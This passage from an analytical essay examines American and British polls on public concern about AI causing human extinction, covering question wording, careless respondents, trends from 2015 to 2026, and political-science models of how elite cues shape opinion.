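In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. Here, the broader event is the human race ending from any cause, including AI. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, who was active in politics as a student. Most then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

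The conjunction fallacy fits these answers only loosely. It is a mistake about probability, while YouGov asked about concern, and people may reasonably care more about a disaster that someone could prevent. People who read about Linda also usually see both descriptions together, and the detailed one matches the picture they have formed of her. YouGov's respondents answered the general question before the survey had mentioned any cause. A rival explanation is therefore that many of them were not thinking about AI or nuclear war until the survey named them.

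The difference between 43% and 46% is too small to show much, given a margin of error of about 3 points. But 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, almost twice as many as were concerned about humanity ending in general. It seems unlikely that so many people made the Linda mistake. The general question probably didn't bring most of the causes to mind.

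Naming a cause seems to raise concern only when people already find the threat believable, though. Asteroids, infertility and aliens all scored below the 43% for extinction in general.

A later survey fits this account. In early 2026, in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, even though nuclear weapons are a technology and far more people had been concerned about them in 2023. The comparison is loose because the surveys were three years apart.

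An experiment could settle this by asking half the sample the general question last, after all nine causes. If respondents simply hadn't been thinking of the causes, concern about extinction in general should rise at least as high as concern about nuclear weapons. If it stayed lower, the explanation would be something more like the conjunction fallacy. For now the evidence favours the first, simpler explanation, which is close to how YouGov explained the result before giving it a label.

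### Asking people to name causes themselves

Pollsters can avoid suggesting AI to respondents by asking an unaided question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. The Existential Risk Observatory had already asked a similar question in the US and the Netherlands, and found about 7% and 11% respectively.

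YouGov has asked an aided version in which people pick up to three causes from a list. In Britain in 2023, about 17% picked robots or AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American citizens, 16% did.

| Cause of extinction | Written in without a list, Britain, 2024 | Picked from a list, Britain, 2023 | Picked from a list, US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
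| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid (or other cosmic event, 2024) | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The gap for AI is wider than it looks. Almost everyone in the 2024 survey filled in all three spaces, while people choosing from YouGov's British list picked about two causes on average. The unaided figures should be higher, then, and they are for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events. Nuclear weapons are an exception mainly because many people just wrote "war"; an estimated 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction of some kind. AI's unaided figure is also lower, but without a similar explanation.

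Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The second reason seems weaker for an anonymous online form, but nobody has tested it directly. The surveys were also run in different years and set different time limits for extinction.

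Still, the 9% who mentioned AI were about as large a share as those who mentioned natural disasters (10%). By the summer of 2024, a small part of the British public thought of AI as a possible cause of human extinction before any pollster raised it.

Letting respondents pick only three items from a list also makes it harder for them to express concern about everything. In 2023, 25% of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending humanity, but in 2025 only 2% picked an alien invasion. The share for AI fell proportionally much less, from 46% to 16%, which suggests that the concern about AI was more serious.

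### Were the young or the old more worried?

YouGov and Monmouth University found opposite age gaps. In YouGov's April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Monmouth's January poll, 46% of adults under 35 were worried, against 61% of those aged 55 and over.

In its release, Monmouth says that concern "decreases with age" but lists figures that increase with age. The mistake is most likely in the wording. The release gives each age group's share of the weighted sample, and combining these shares with the printed figures gives the published total of 55%. Swapping the figures for the youngest and oldest groups gives 53%.

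Careless answering is a plausible explanation, because it is most common among people who claim to be young. When Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. A more worrying example is a December 2023 poll which reported that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies it as a joint survey by *The Economist* and YouGov. Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel a month later, and 3% of young adults agreed. On a question about abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll took a restrictive view, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

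Suppose a share *b* of the respondents who say they are under 30 answer carelessly and always say they are concerned, and a share *p* of the others really are concerned. Then *b* + (1 − *b*)*p* will appear concerned. In an earlier Pew study, 15% of opt-in respondents under 30 said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions. If *b* was also 15% in YouGov's poll, where 60% appeared concerned, *p* would be 53%. For *p* to match Monmouth's 46%, *b* would have to be about 26%, and for it to match the 30% found among the oldest group, *b* would have to be 43%.

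A 25-point error, as large as the one in the abortion poll, would lower 60% to 35% and nearly close the gap. But Pew picked that poll because its results looked suspicious, so its error was probably larger than usual.

The other threats in YouGov's poll give mixed evidence. The age gap for alien invasion was about as large as the one for AI, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Careless answers might produce this pattern, because people who say they are concerned about everything distort the figures for rare concerns most. With *b* at 15%, a true 10% would appear as 24%, while a true 60% would rise only to 66%. But the age gap was just as large for climate change, where a real difference between young and old is plausible.

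On YouGov's 2025 list, where respondents couldn't say yes to everything, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Only 2% of each group picked aliens, so random ticking can't have added much. Elsey and Moss also found that older people were less likely to expect extinction from AI, in a survey that excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. Both samples came from opt-in panels, but these results are harder to attribute to carelessness than YouGov's 30-point gap.

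Careless answers probably exaggerated the age gap in YouGov's April poll, but they are unlikely to have reversed it. Some of the disagreement may come from Monmouth's poll. Its margin of error was 5.7 points for the whole sample and larger for each age group, so a 15-point difference is only just beyond what chance could produce. Its interviewers also described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which might alarm older people more, and the interviews ended before GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared. It would be unwise to base any explanation of the public's concern on which generation was most worried.

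### Few voters treat AI as a priority

The clearest evidence that people can expect disaster without giving it much attention comes from the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

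About 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. So about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Most voters who ranked AI as a top issue were evidently concerned about something other than extinction.

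Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly once they do. People may also think extinction is too far off to matter at the next election, or doubt that politicians could prevent it.

However, people can have real opinions about an issue they rarely name as important. On 26 May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words. Only 1% of the answers were about technology, and only 1% were about the climate, yet few people would conclude that Americans have no real opinions about climate change. Voters named the economy most often (34%) and rarely named distant dangers of any kind.

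### What a single figure can support

One argument for taking the 46% seriously is that noise should not produce such consistent results. YouGov got the same total from two differently designed polls in April, and 43% in November. Monmouth University found even more worry in a telephone poll, where respondents could not click through the questions to collect a reward.

That is good evidence against the objection that one odd question or one bad panel produced the result. It is weaker evidence against Converse's argument, because a total can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions. Better evidence is that people distinguished between threats. If they had answered at random, about as many would have been concerned about aliens as about nuclear weapons, but 25% were concerned about aliens and 66% about nuclear weapons. The figure for AI was in between, and well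 above the one for aliens.

Answers about AI can also change with the wording of the question. Monmouth found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Opinion can hardly have improved that much while warnings about AI were filling the news. Rethink Priorities pointed to Monmouth's phrase about computers that think for themselves, which may make people imagine hostile machines. Its own survey also offered more grades of good and harm. Concern about extinction also changed after 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that YouGov found 36% concerned in late 2024.

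The 46% therefore suggests only that, in April 2023, something like two in five Americans would call themselves concerned about AI extinction once someone raised the possibility. It doesn't show that they had thought about it before, expected it to happen, worried about it a lot or wanted politicians to put it first. When pollsters asked about those things more directly, the numbers were usually much lower.

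Changes in poll results over time are easier to interpret than any single result. If a pollster repeats the same question in the same way, agreement bias, careless answers and the effect of naming AI should distort each result by a similar amount, so most of the distortion cancels out when the results are compared.

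## Was the public worried before 2023, and how much did concern rise?

Monmouth University asked Americans about extinction from AI more than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It telephoned a random sample of 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015. 44% said they were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% said they were not. Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023.

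Only 12% of these people had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 35% had heard nothing about them, and 30% had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". People who had heard more were no more worried. The worried share was 44% among those who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing.

Worry varied much more with education. Among people with no education beyond high school, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. People who did not rely on computers and other technology at all in their daily lives were also more likely to be worried (56%) than those who relied on them a great deal (36%). This looks more like a general distrust of machines than a response to arguments about AI, since graduates were the most likely to have heard those arguments.

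### Hawking, Musk and science fiction

A few months before the poll, in October 2014, Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Both warnings were widely reported, so some of the 44% may have been repeating them.

But people who followed news about AI were no more worried than people who had heard nothing about it, which suggests that the warnings did not cause much of the worry. A proper test would need a poll on the same question from before October 2014, but the list of American surveys kept by AI Impacts begins with Monmouth's 2015 poll. The nearest substitute is a broader question that Cambridge Reports asked in 1987 and Monmouth repeated. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was 39% in 1987 and 42% in 2015, while the share who expected more good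 than harm fell from 20% to 11%. So a pessimistic view of AI was common long before Musk and Hawking spoke about it, although the question was not specifically about extinction.

There is little evidence on whether science fiction, an obvious possible cause, made the public worry about AI. When a 2019 poll found that most voters saw AI as a threat, two of the outlets that covered it mentioned *The Terminator*, but that is evidence of how journalists thought about the subject more than how voters did. In Britain, YouGov found in 2023 that only 17% of people thought first of AI's "apocalyptic potential" when the topic came up, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Films may still have shaped what people imagine when a pollster mentions extinction, but none of these surveys compared people who had seen such films with people who had not.

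### Other polls before ChatGPT

HarrisX, an online polling company, and ScottRasmussen.com, a website that publishes daily poll results, conducted the 2019 poll of 1,004 registered voters on 17–18 April. Their release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. The political site Hot Air quotes the wording more fully in *Poll* (2019): 57% thought AI was "at least somewhat of a threat to the human race", and 43% disagreed. About 16% called the threat very serious, according to KREM's *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*. KREM reported in that headline that fear was rising, but a single poll can't show a change over time.

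The two figures add up to 100%, so the pollsters evidently had no category for people who were unsure, which makes the result hard to compare with others. In 2018, for example, the think tank Brookings found that 32% of Americans considered AI a threat to humans and 24% did not, leaving 44% who took neither side. To make the polls easier to compare, the table counts only people who took a side, both in the earlier polls and in two from 2023. The Morning Consult and Brookings figures come from AI Impacts.

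| Poll | What people were asked | Yes | No | Yes, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, April 2015 | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% | 44% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 62% |
| Brookings, 2018 | AI is a threat to humans | 32% | 24% | 57% |
| HarrisX, April 2019 | AI is at least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% | 43% | 57% |
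| Monmouth, January 2023 | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 55% | 44% | 56% |
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 40% | 53% |

From 2017 onwards, the last column stays between 53% and 62%, including after the release of ChatGPT and in the first days after the pause letter. The comparison is rough because the questions differ a lot.

Morning Consult asked people whether they agreed with a strong claim, which tends to inflate agreement, and some of Brookings' respondents may have been thinking of job losses. Leaving out undecided respondents also assumes that they would have split like everyone else. Still, nothing in the polls suggests that worry was rare before ChatGPT, and much of the rise since 2015 may have happened by 2019.

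### Monmouth's poll of January 2023

Monmouth University repeated its question on 26–30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and two months before the pause letter. That timing makes this the most useful single poll for distinguishing between explanations for the rise in concern. By then 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT, and Monmouth found that 55% were worried about extinction, 11 points more than in 2015.

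Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, and the margin on the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

Monmouth adjusted the 2023 margin of error for the design of its sample, but did not adjust the 2015 margin. The adjustment made the 2023 margin about 1.65 times as large as it would be for a simple random sample of 805 people. Enlarging the 2015 margin by the same factor gives 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference becomes about 7.7. The rise of 11 points still exceeds that margin, but the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

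Most of the change was at the two ends of the scale. The share who were very worried about extinction rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%. General pessimism about AI hardly changed. In both years, about 73% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and just over 40% expected AI to do more harm than good.

Part of the 11-point rise could come from the questions that preceded the one on extinction. In 2023, Monmouth first asked about students cheating with ChatGPT and about news articles written by AI. Just before the extinction question, it asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. It had asked none of these in 2015. Someone who has just considered whether AI needs the same controls as medicine may be more likely to call it dangerous.

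Greater exposure to news about AI is a less promising explanation than it first appears. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. Suppose that worry within each group had stayed at its 2015 level and only the sizes of the groups had changed. Worry overall would then have been:

0.35 × 44% + 0.52 × 42% + 0.13 × 47% ≈ 43%

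That is a point lower than in 2015. Worry must therefore have risen within the groups. Monmouth found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing. The age figures also support this. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%, but worry rose only from 42% to 46%. Among those aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. These groups are small, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

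This fits poorly with both the elite explanation and the chatbot explanation, which predict more worry among people who have heard more. It does not refute either, because people can pick up a general mood from friends or headlines and still tell an interviewer that they have heard only a little.

A larger survey from the same weeks found that agreement with a milder statement had grown since 2018. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reports on 4,000 Americans surveyed by YouGov between 17 January and 8 February, before the pause letter. 91% agreed that AI "requires careful management", up from 83% in 2018. The share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%, and the share who said they didn't know fell by six points. People can want a technology managed carefully for many reasons besides extinction, but agreement bias cannot easily explain a 19-point rise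 on an unchanged statement.

### AI's rank among threats

Worry about AI was common before 2023, but when people compared AI with other dangers, they ranked it near the bottom. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. Each person rated the likelihood and impact of some of 15 global risks.

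GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the average likelihood and impact ratings for 15 risks. People put the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters were rated most likely, at 69%. AI's impact score of 2.29 was the second lowest, above the failure to address climate change (2.25) and well below weapons of mass destruction (3.04). Since climate change scored lowest, a low impact score clearly doesn't mean that nobody cared about a threat. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than people. Only 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, a category that included human extinction.

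In Britain, the share of people picking robots or AI from YouGov's list of causes of extinction barely changed for six years, from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, and then rose to 17% by mid-2023. Even if each sample had contained only 1,000 people, the margin of error on that 10-point rise would be about 3 points. AI was the only cause on the list to gain over those 15 months.

The share of Britons who thought human extinction likely in their lifetime stayed at around 10%, but the causes they had in mind changed, as one would expect if AI had become more salient.

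Answers to a second question in the same British series shifted earlier. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI was 27% in 2016, 44% in February 2022 and 64% in 2023, so almost half of the rise came before ChatGPT. Support for planning could grow for years without AI displacing nuclear war or climate change, because people could support plans for any number of threats but pick only three likely causes of extinction.

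The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans its unaided question since December 2022. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" among their three answers. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the share at 7% in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023.

With 300 people in each survey, that is a change from about 21 people to about 36. The margin on the difference is:

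1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 4.7 points

The 5-point rise only just exceeds what chance could produce, and the calculation treats Prolific volunteers as a random sample. The British result is much more certain, but both series moved in the same direction at about the same time.

The Observatory loosely calls this share "awareness". A reader of an earlier Existential Risk Observatory post objected that someone may know the arguments about AI and still think three other threats more likely. The author accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much. The question works well enough as a measure of AI's rank among threats.

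### Concern before and after the warnings

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked its broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned as 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew ran the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey that summer. The release therefore had little immediate effect on concern, and the 14-point rise came over the next eight months.

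Concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 points among those aged 50 and over.

| Series | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to February 2023 | April to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, US: worried about extinction | 44% (2015) | 55% | |
| Dreksler and colleagues, US: totally agree that AI needs careful management | 52% (2018) | 71% | |
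| Pew, US: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 38% | 52% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, US: name AI unprompted | | 7% | 12% |
| YouGov, Britain: pick AI from a list | 7% (2022) | | 17% |

Monmouth's and Dreksler's series had risen before the pause letter, but their previous readings were five or more years old, so the rise could have happened at any time in between. The Pew and Observatory series rose after December 2022, during months that included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the spread of ChatGPT. None of the five series has readings from both just before and just after the pause letter.

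Comparing different pollsters is a rough substitute. Among people who took a side, 56% were worried in Monmouth's January poll and 53% were concerned in YouGov's poll of 3 April, five days after news of the letter broke. If the letter had caused a large jump in concern, YouGov's figure should have been clearly higher. But these differences between the polls could hide a moderate effect: Monmouth polled by telephone and YouGov online, and Monmouth's "could eventually pose a threat" is easier to worry about than YouGov's "will cause the end".

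The CAIS statement allows a cleaner test, because Rethink Priorities measured daily worry before and after it, in April and June, and found little change. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities could not rule out no change, or even a very slight fall in worry.

However, the comparison can't measure how the pause letter affected concern, because the first poll came two weeks after the letter made news and any effect was already in the baseline. The comparison also doesn't isolate fear of extinction. Rethink Priorities asked about the likelihood of extinction in both months, but the answers can't be compared because the April poll offered a scale of words and the June poll asked for a percentage.

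Attitudes to AI that generates text did not worsen that spring either. In two YouGov polls listed by AI Impacts, the share of Americans who thought it was good for society rose from 13% in January 2023 to 19% in late May, while the share who thought it was bad went from 36% to 34%. Opinion became slightly more positive during the same months in which the technology's makers were warning about future AI.

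### Since 2023

If the public had simply been growing more afraid of AI since ChatGPT, every series should have kept climbing. They went in different directions.

| Series, US | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about extinction | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 35% (June) | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
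| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Existential Risk Observatory: name AI unprompted | 12% (April) | 15% (April) | 24% (December) | 34% (summer) |

Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The last of these polls, which MarketingProfs reported, had 1,110 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The share of people expecting AI to harm society hardly changed over much the same period. Concern about extinction may have faded as the warnings of 2023 receded, which would fit the explanation that the public was following elites, since a settled worry from before 2023 should not have fallen so far.

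Concern then rose again, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). If both polls had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin on the difference is 5.7, so the rise is barely distinguishable from chance. But the share expecting negative effects on society also rose, from 40% to 47%, and was still 46% the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

YouGov's latest figures, from September 2026, are split by ideology. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives stayed at about 44%. Concern among all Americans has therefore probably risen since 2023, unless moderates have become much less concerned.

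The Observatory's series has risen the most. The rise from 12% to 15% was well within its margin of error, but the later rises, to 24% and then to 34%, exceeded their margins of about 6 and 7 points. The author thinks faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported stories about rogue AI caused the latest rise, but warns that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also came after that summer's news. It reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In January 2023, 25% had answered "very worried" to a similar Monmouth question, but the two questions differ, so the gap can't be treated as a measured rise. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm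 and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

Pew's figure has stayed within two points of 52% since 2023. But among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

### The limits of timing as evidence

More than two in five Americans said they were worried when asked in 2015, and more than half did in January 2023. This rules out the simplest version of the elite explanation, that the warnings of spring 2023 created a new fear. The clearest rise during 2023 was in AI's place among the threats that people picked or named for themselves.

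Timing is much less useful for explaining that rise, because the events of early 2023 came so close together and most of the surveys were months or years apart. Media coverage could also have influenced polls taken before the pause letter. Newspapers and television had been covering ChatGPT since December 2022, so Monmouth's respondents could have been reacting to the chatbot, to reports about it, or to warnings they half remembered from Hawking and Musk.

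A flat trend in concern also doesn't prove that a warning had no effect. Some people may have become more worried after the CAIS statement while others became less worried after finding a chatbot useful. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that even comparable long-run totals are rare.

Of the 4,000 Americans whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed in early 2023, 775 had also answered the 2018 survey, so comparing their answers can show who changed their minds. But any change over those five years could reflect the release of ChatGPT or anything people had heard about AI before it.

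## How do publics take cues from elites?

Political scientists have faced the same timing problem in studying opinion on wars, welfare cuts and climate change. One solution is to look at who changed their minds as well as when, because people who ignore the news are less likely to be following the elites who appear in it.

### Zaller's receive-accept-sample model

The best-known account of how elites influence opinion is political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that people rarely have a fixed opinion on a particular issue. When asked, they put together an answer from whichever ideas come to mind, many of which come from elites through the media. His receive-accept-sample model divides this process into three steps.

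A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who pay more attention to an issue receive more of the messages about it. In 2023, someone who never read about technology could easily have missed the pause letter.

The person then accepts or rejects the message. People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, meaning lasting leanings such as party, values or religion. But they can only do so if they have what the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* calls "the contextual information necessary to perceive a relationship" between the message and their predispositions. A conservative who doesn't know that a proposal comes from liberal politicians may accept it.

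Finally, when a pollster asks a question, people sample from the ideas they have accepted, and ideas they have thought about recently come to mind more easily. In the wording reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, people answer "by averaging across the considerations" that come to mind most easily. Someone who has accepted two reasons to worry about AI and two reasons not to might say "somewhat concerned" just after reading about Hinton's resignation and "not very concerned" a month later, without having changed their mind about anything. People who keep switching sides may therefore have several conflicting ideas about an issue rather than none, which offers another explanation for the unstable answers that Converse found.

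The first two steps give a simple formula for how likely a message is to change someone's opinion:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, having received)

Attention affects both terms. It makes people more likely to receive a message but also better at spotting a conflict with what they already believe. The table uses invented numbers for messages that conflict with most people's predispositions and messages that don't.

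| Attention to the issue | Receive the message | Accept it if it conflicts | Change if it conflicts | Accept it if it doesn't conflict | Change if it doesn't conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 90% | 81% |

When a message from elites conflicts with people's predispositions, moderately attentive people change their views the most. Inattentive people seldom hear the message, though they would accept it if they did. Highly attentive people nearly always hear it but usually know reasons to reject it.

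This result depends on how far the message spreads. If coverage were so heavy that 80% of inattentive people received the message, and 90% of those accepted it, 72% of all inattentive people would change their opinion. In the other two groups, only 60% and 20% would change their opinion even if everyone received the message.

### When elites agree and when they divide

If elites agree, people have little reason to resist the message. Attentive people of all parties move towards the elites' view, while inattentive people mostly stay where they were (last column of the table). Zaller called this the mainstream effect.

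Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages to explain what happens when elites disagree. Suppose the leaders of Party A warn about a danger and the leaders of Party B dismiss it. If 90% of Party A's attentive supporters receive each message, and of those, 90% accept the warning and 10% accept the dismissal, then 81% of these supporters have accepted the warning and 9% the dismissal. For Party B's attentive supporters, the percentages are reversed. Inattentive supporters of both parties seldom receive either message and accept most of what they do hear, so they hardly move apart. Zaller's polarisation effect is this tendency for attentive supporters to divide more than inattentive ones.

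Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964 the US Senate voted 88–2 to authorise military force, and leaders of both parties supported the war. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) reports that over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argues that the antiwar message was still so faint that only the most attentive liberals received it, while moderately attentive ones mainly heard the much louder case for the war. If liberals had been thinking the war over for themselves, it would be hard to explain why some of them became more supportive at first.

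Another example is the US budget deficit. In December 2007, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By December 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap was widest among the best-informed people, who should have been the most able to judge the deficit for themselves. Zaller acknowledged that these polls contain no direct evidence of what people had read or heard, but the reversal among informed people is hard to explain without elite cues.

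The mainstream effect seems the more relevant of the two, because the parties had not yet taken sides on AI in the spring of 2023. But the experts were not unanimous, and anyone who read widely could have found AI researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated.

### Voters who followed their leaders

It is hard to tell from a single poll whether voters follow politicians. Supporters who share a candidate's views on pensions may have chosen the candidate for those views or picked them up from the candidate.

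Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), separated these possibilities with panel surveys, in which researchers interview the same people several times. Suppose a candidate takes a stand on an issue during a campaign, and some supporters disagreed with it in their first interview. If policy matters most to these people, they should stop supporting the candidate. If they take their views from the candidate, they should keep supporting the candidate and change their minds about the policy.

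Lenz found that voters tended to stay with candidates whose policies they disagreed with. According to the University of California's summary, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), voters in presidential elections judge candidates by their performance instead. Zaller considers Lenz's finding perhaps the most "ironclad" evidence so far that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues.

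Lenz also found that people who adopted their party's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they voted. Zaller wonders whether such opinions are just lip service, though he adds that Lenz's result covers only a few cases and a short period. If many people picked up their concern about AI this way, that could help explain why so few voters who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue.

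The most striking evidence from outside election campaigns comes from Denmark. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) wanted to observe a party as it changed its position on a major issue, which rarely happens. They expected Danish parties to propose welfare cuts after the 2008 financial crisis, so they began asking a panel of citizens about possible cuts before any party had suggested them. They interviewed the panel five times in 2010 and 2011.

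During that period the governing Liberal Party reversed its position on two popular programmes. It halved the time for which people could draw unemployment benefits, from four years to two, with the support of the Danish People's Party. Later, in a New Year's speech, the prime minister proposed abolishing an early retirement scheme. Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full support for the cut:

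| Proposed cut | Whose voters | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the benefit period | Liberal Party and Danish People's Party | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Abolish early retirement | Liberal Party | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Voters for other parties did not change their opinions, even though everyone in Denmark was living through the same economic crisis and seeing the same news. If the crisis itself had convinced people that cuts were necessary, other parties' voters should have changed their minds too. The researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly, so the change among the party's voters can't have come from opponents of the cuts leaving the party.

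Slothuus and Bisgaard also write that the parties moved supporters from opposing the cuts to favouring them. This can be true of only some supporters, because the averages were already above the middle of the scale before the parties changed position. The result also concerns people following a party they had already chosen. Hardly anyone in 2023 had that sort of attachment to Geoffrey Hinton or the Future of Life Institute, so it would be surprising if their warnings had an equally large effect.

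Experiments may underestimate the influence of parties. Slothuus points out in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* that participants often know where the parties stand before an experimenter tells them. Researchers call such people "pretreated".

### Climate change: politicians against the weather

The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried about global warming "a great deal" rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, although the scientific evidence stayed consistent. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) compared extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy groups and elite cues as possible causes of such swings.

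Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and J. Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys of 84,086 people into a quarterly index of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. To measure elite cues, they counted statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills and congressional hearings. They also allowed for the state of the economy, the price of oil and deaths in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

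According to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, then rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007. As it rose, Republicans in Congress voted against environmental measures less often, and prominent Republican senators such as John McCain worked with Democrats on climate legislation. In 2008 Republican opposition began to increase, the economy went into crisis, and by the end of the year the index had fallen below 45. It rose again in the spring of 2009, while Democrats were promoting a climate bill, and then fell.

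Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Democrats' statements raised it, and Republicans' votes against environmental measures lowered it. Neither extreme weather nor new research in scientific journals had a measurable effect on national opinion, though major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small one. Media coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on the economy and on what politicians were doing.

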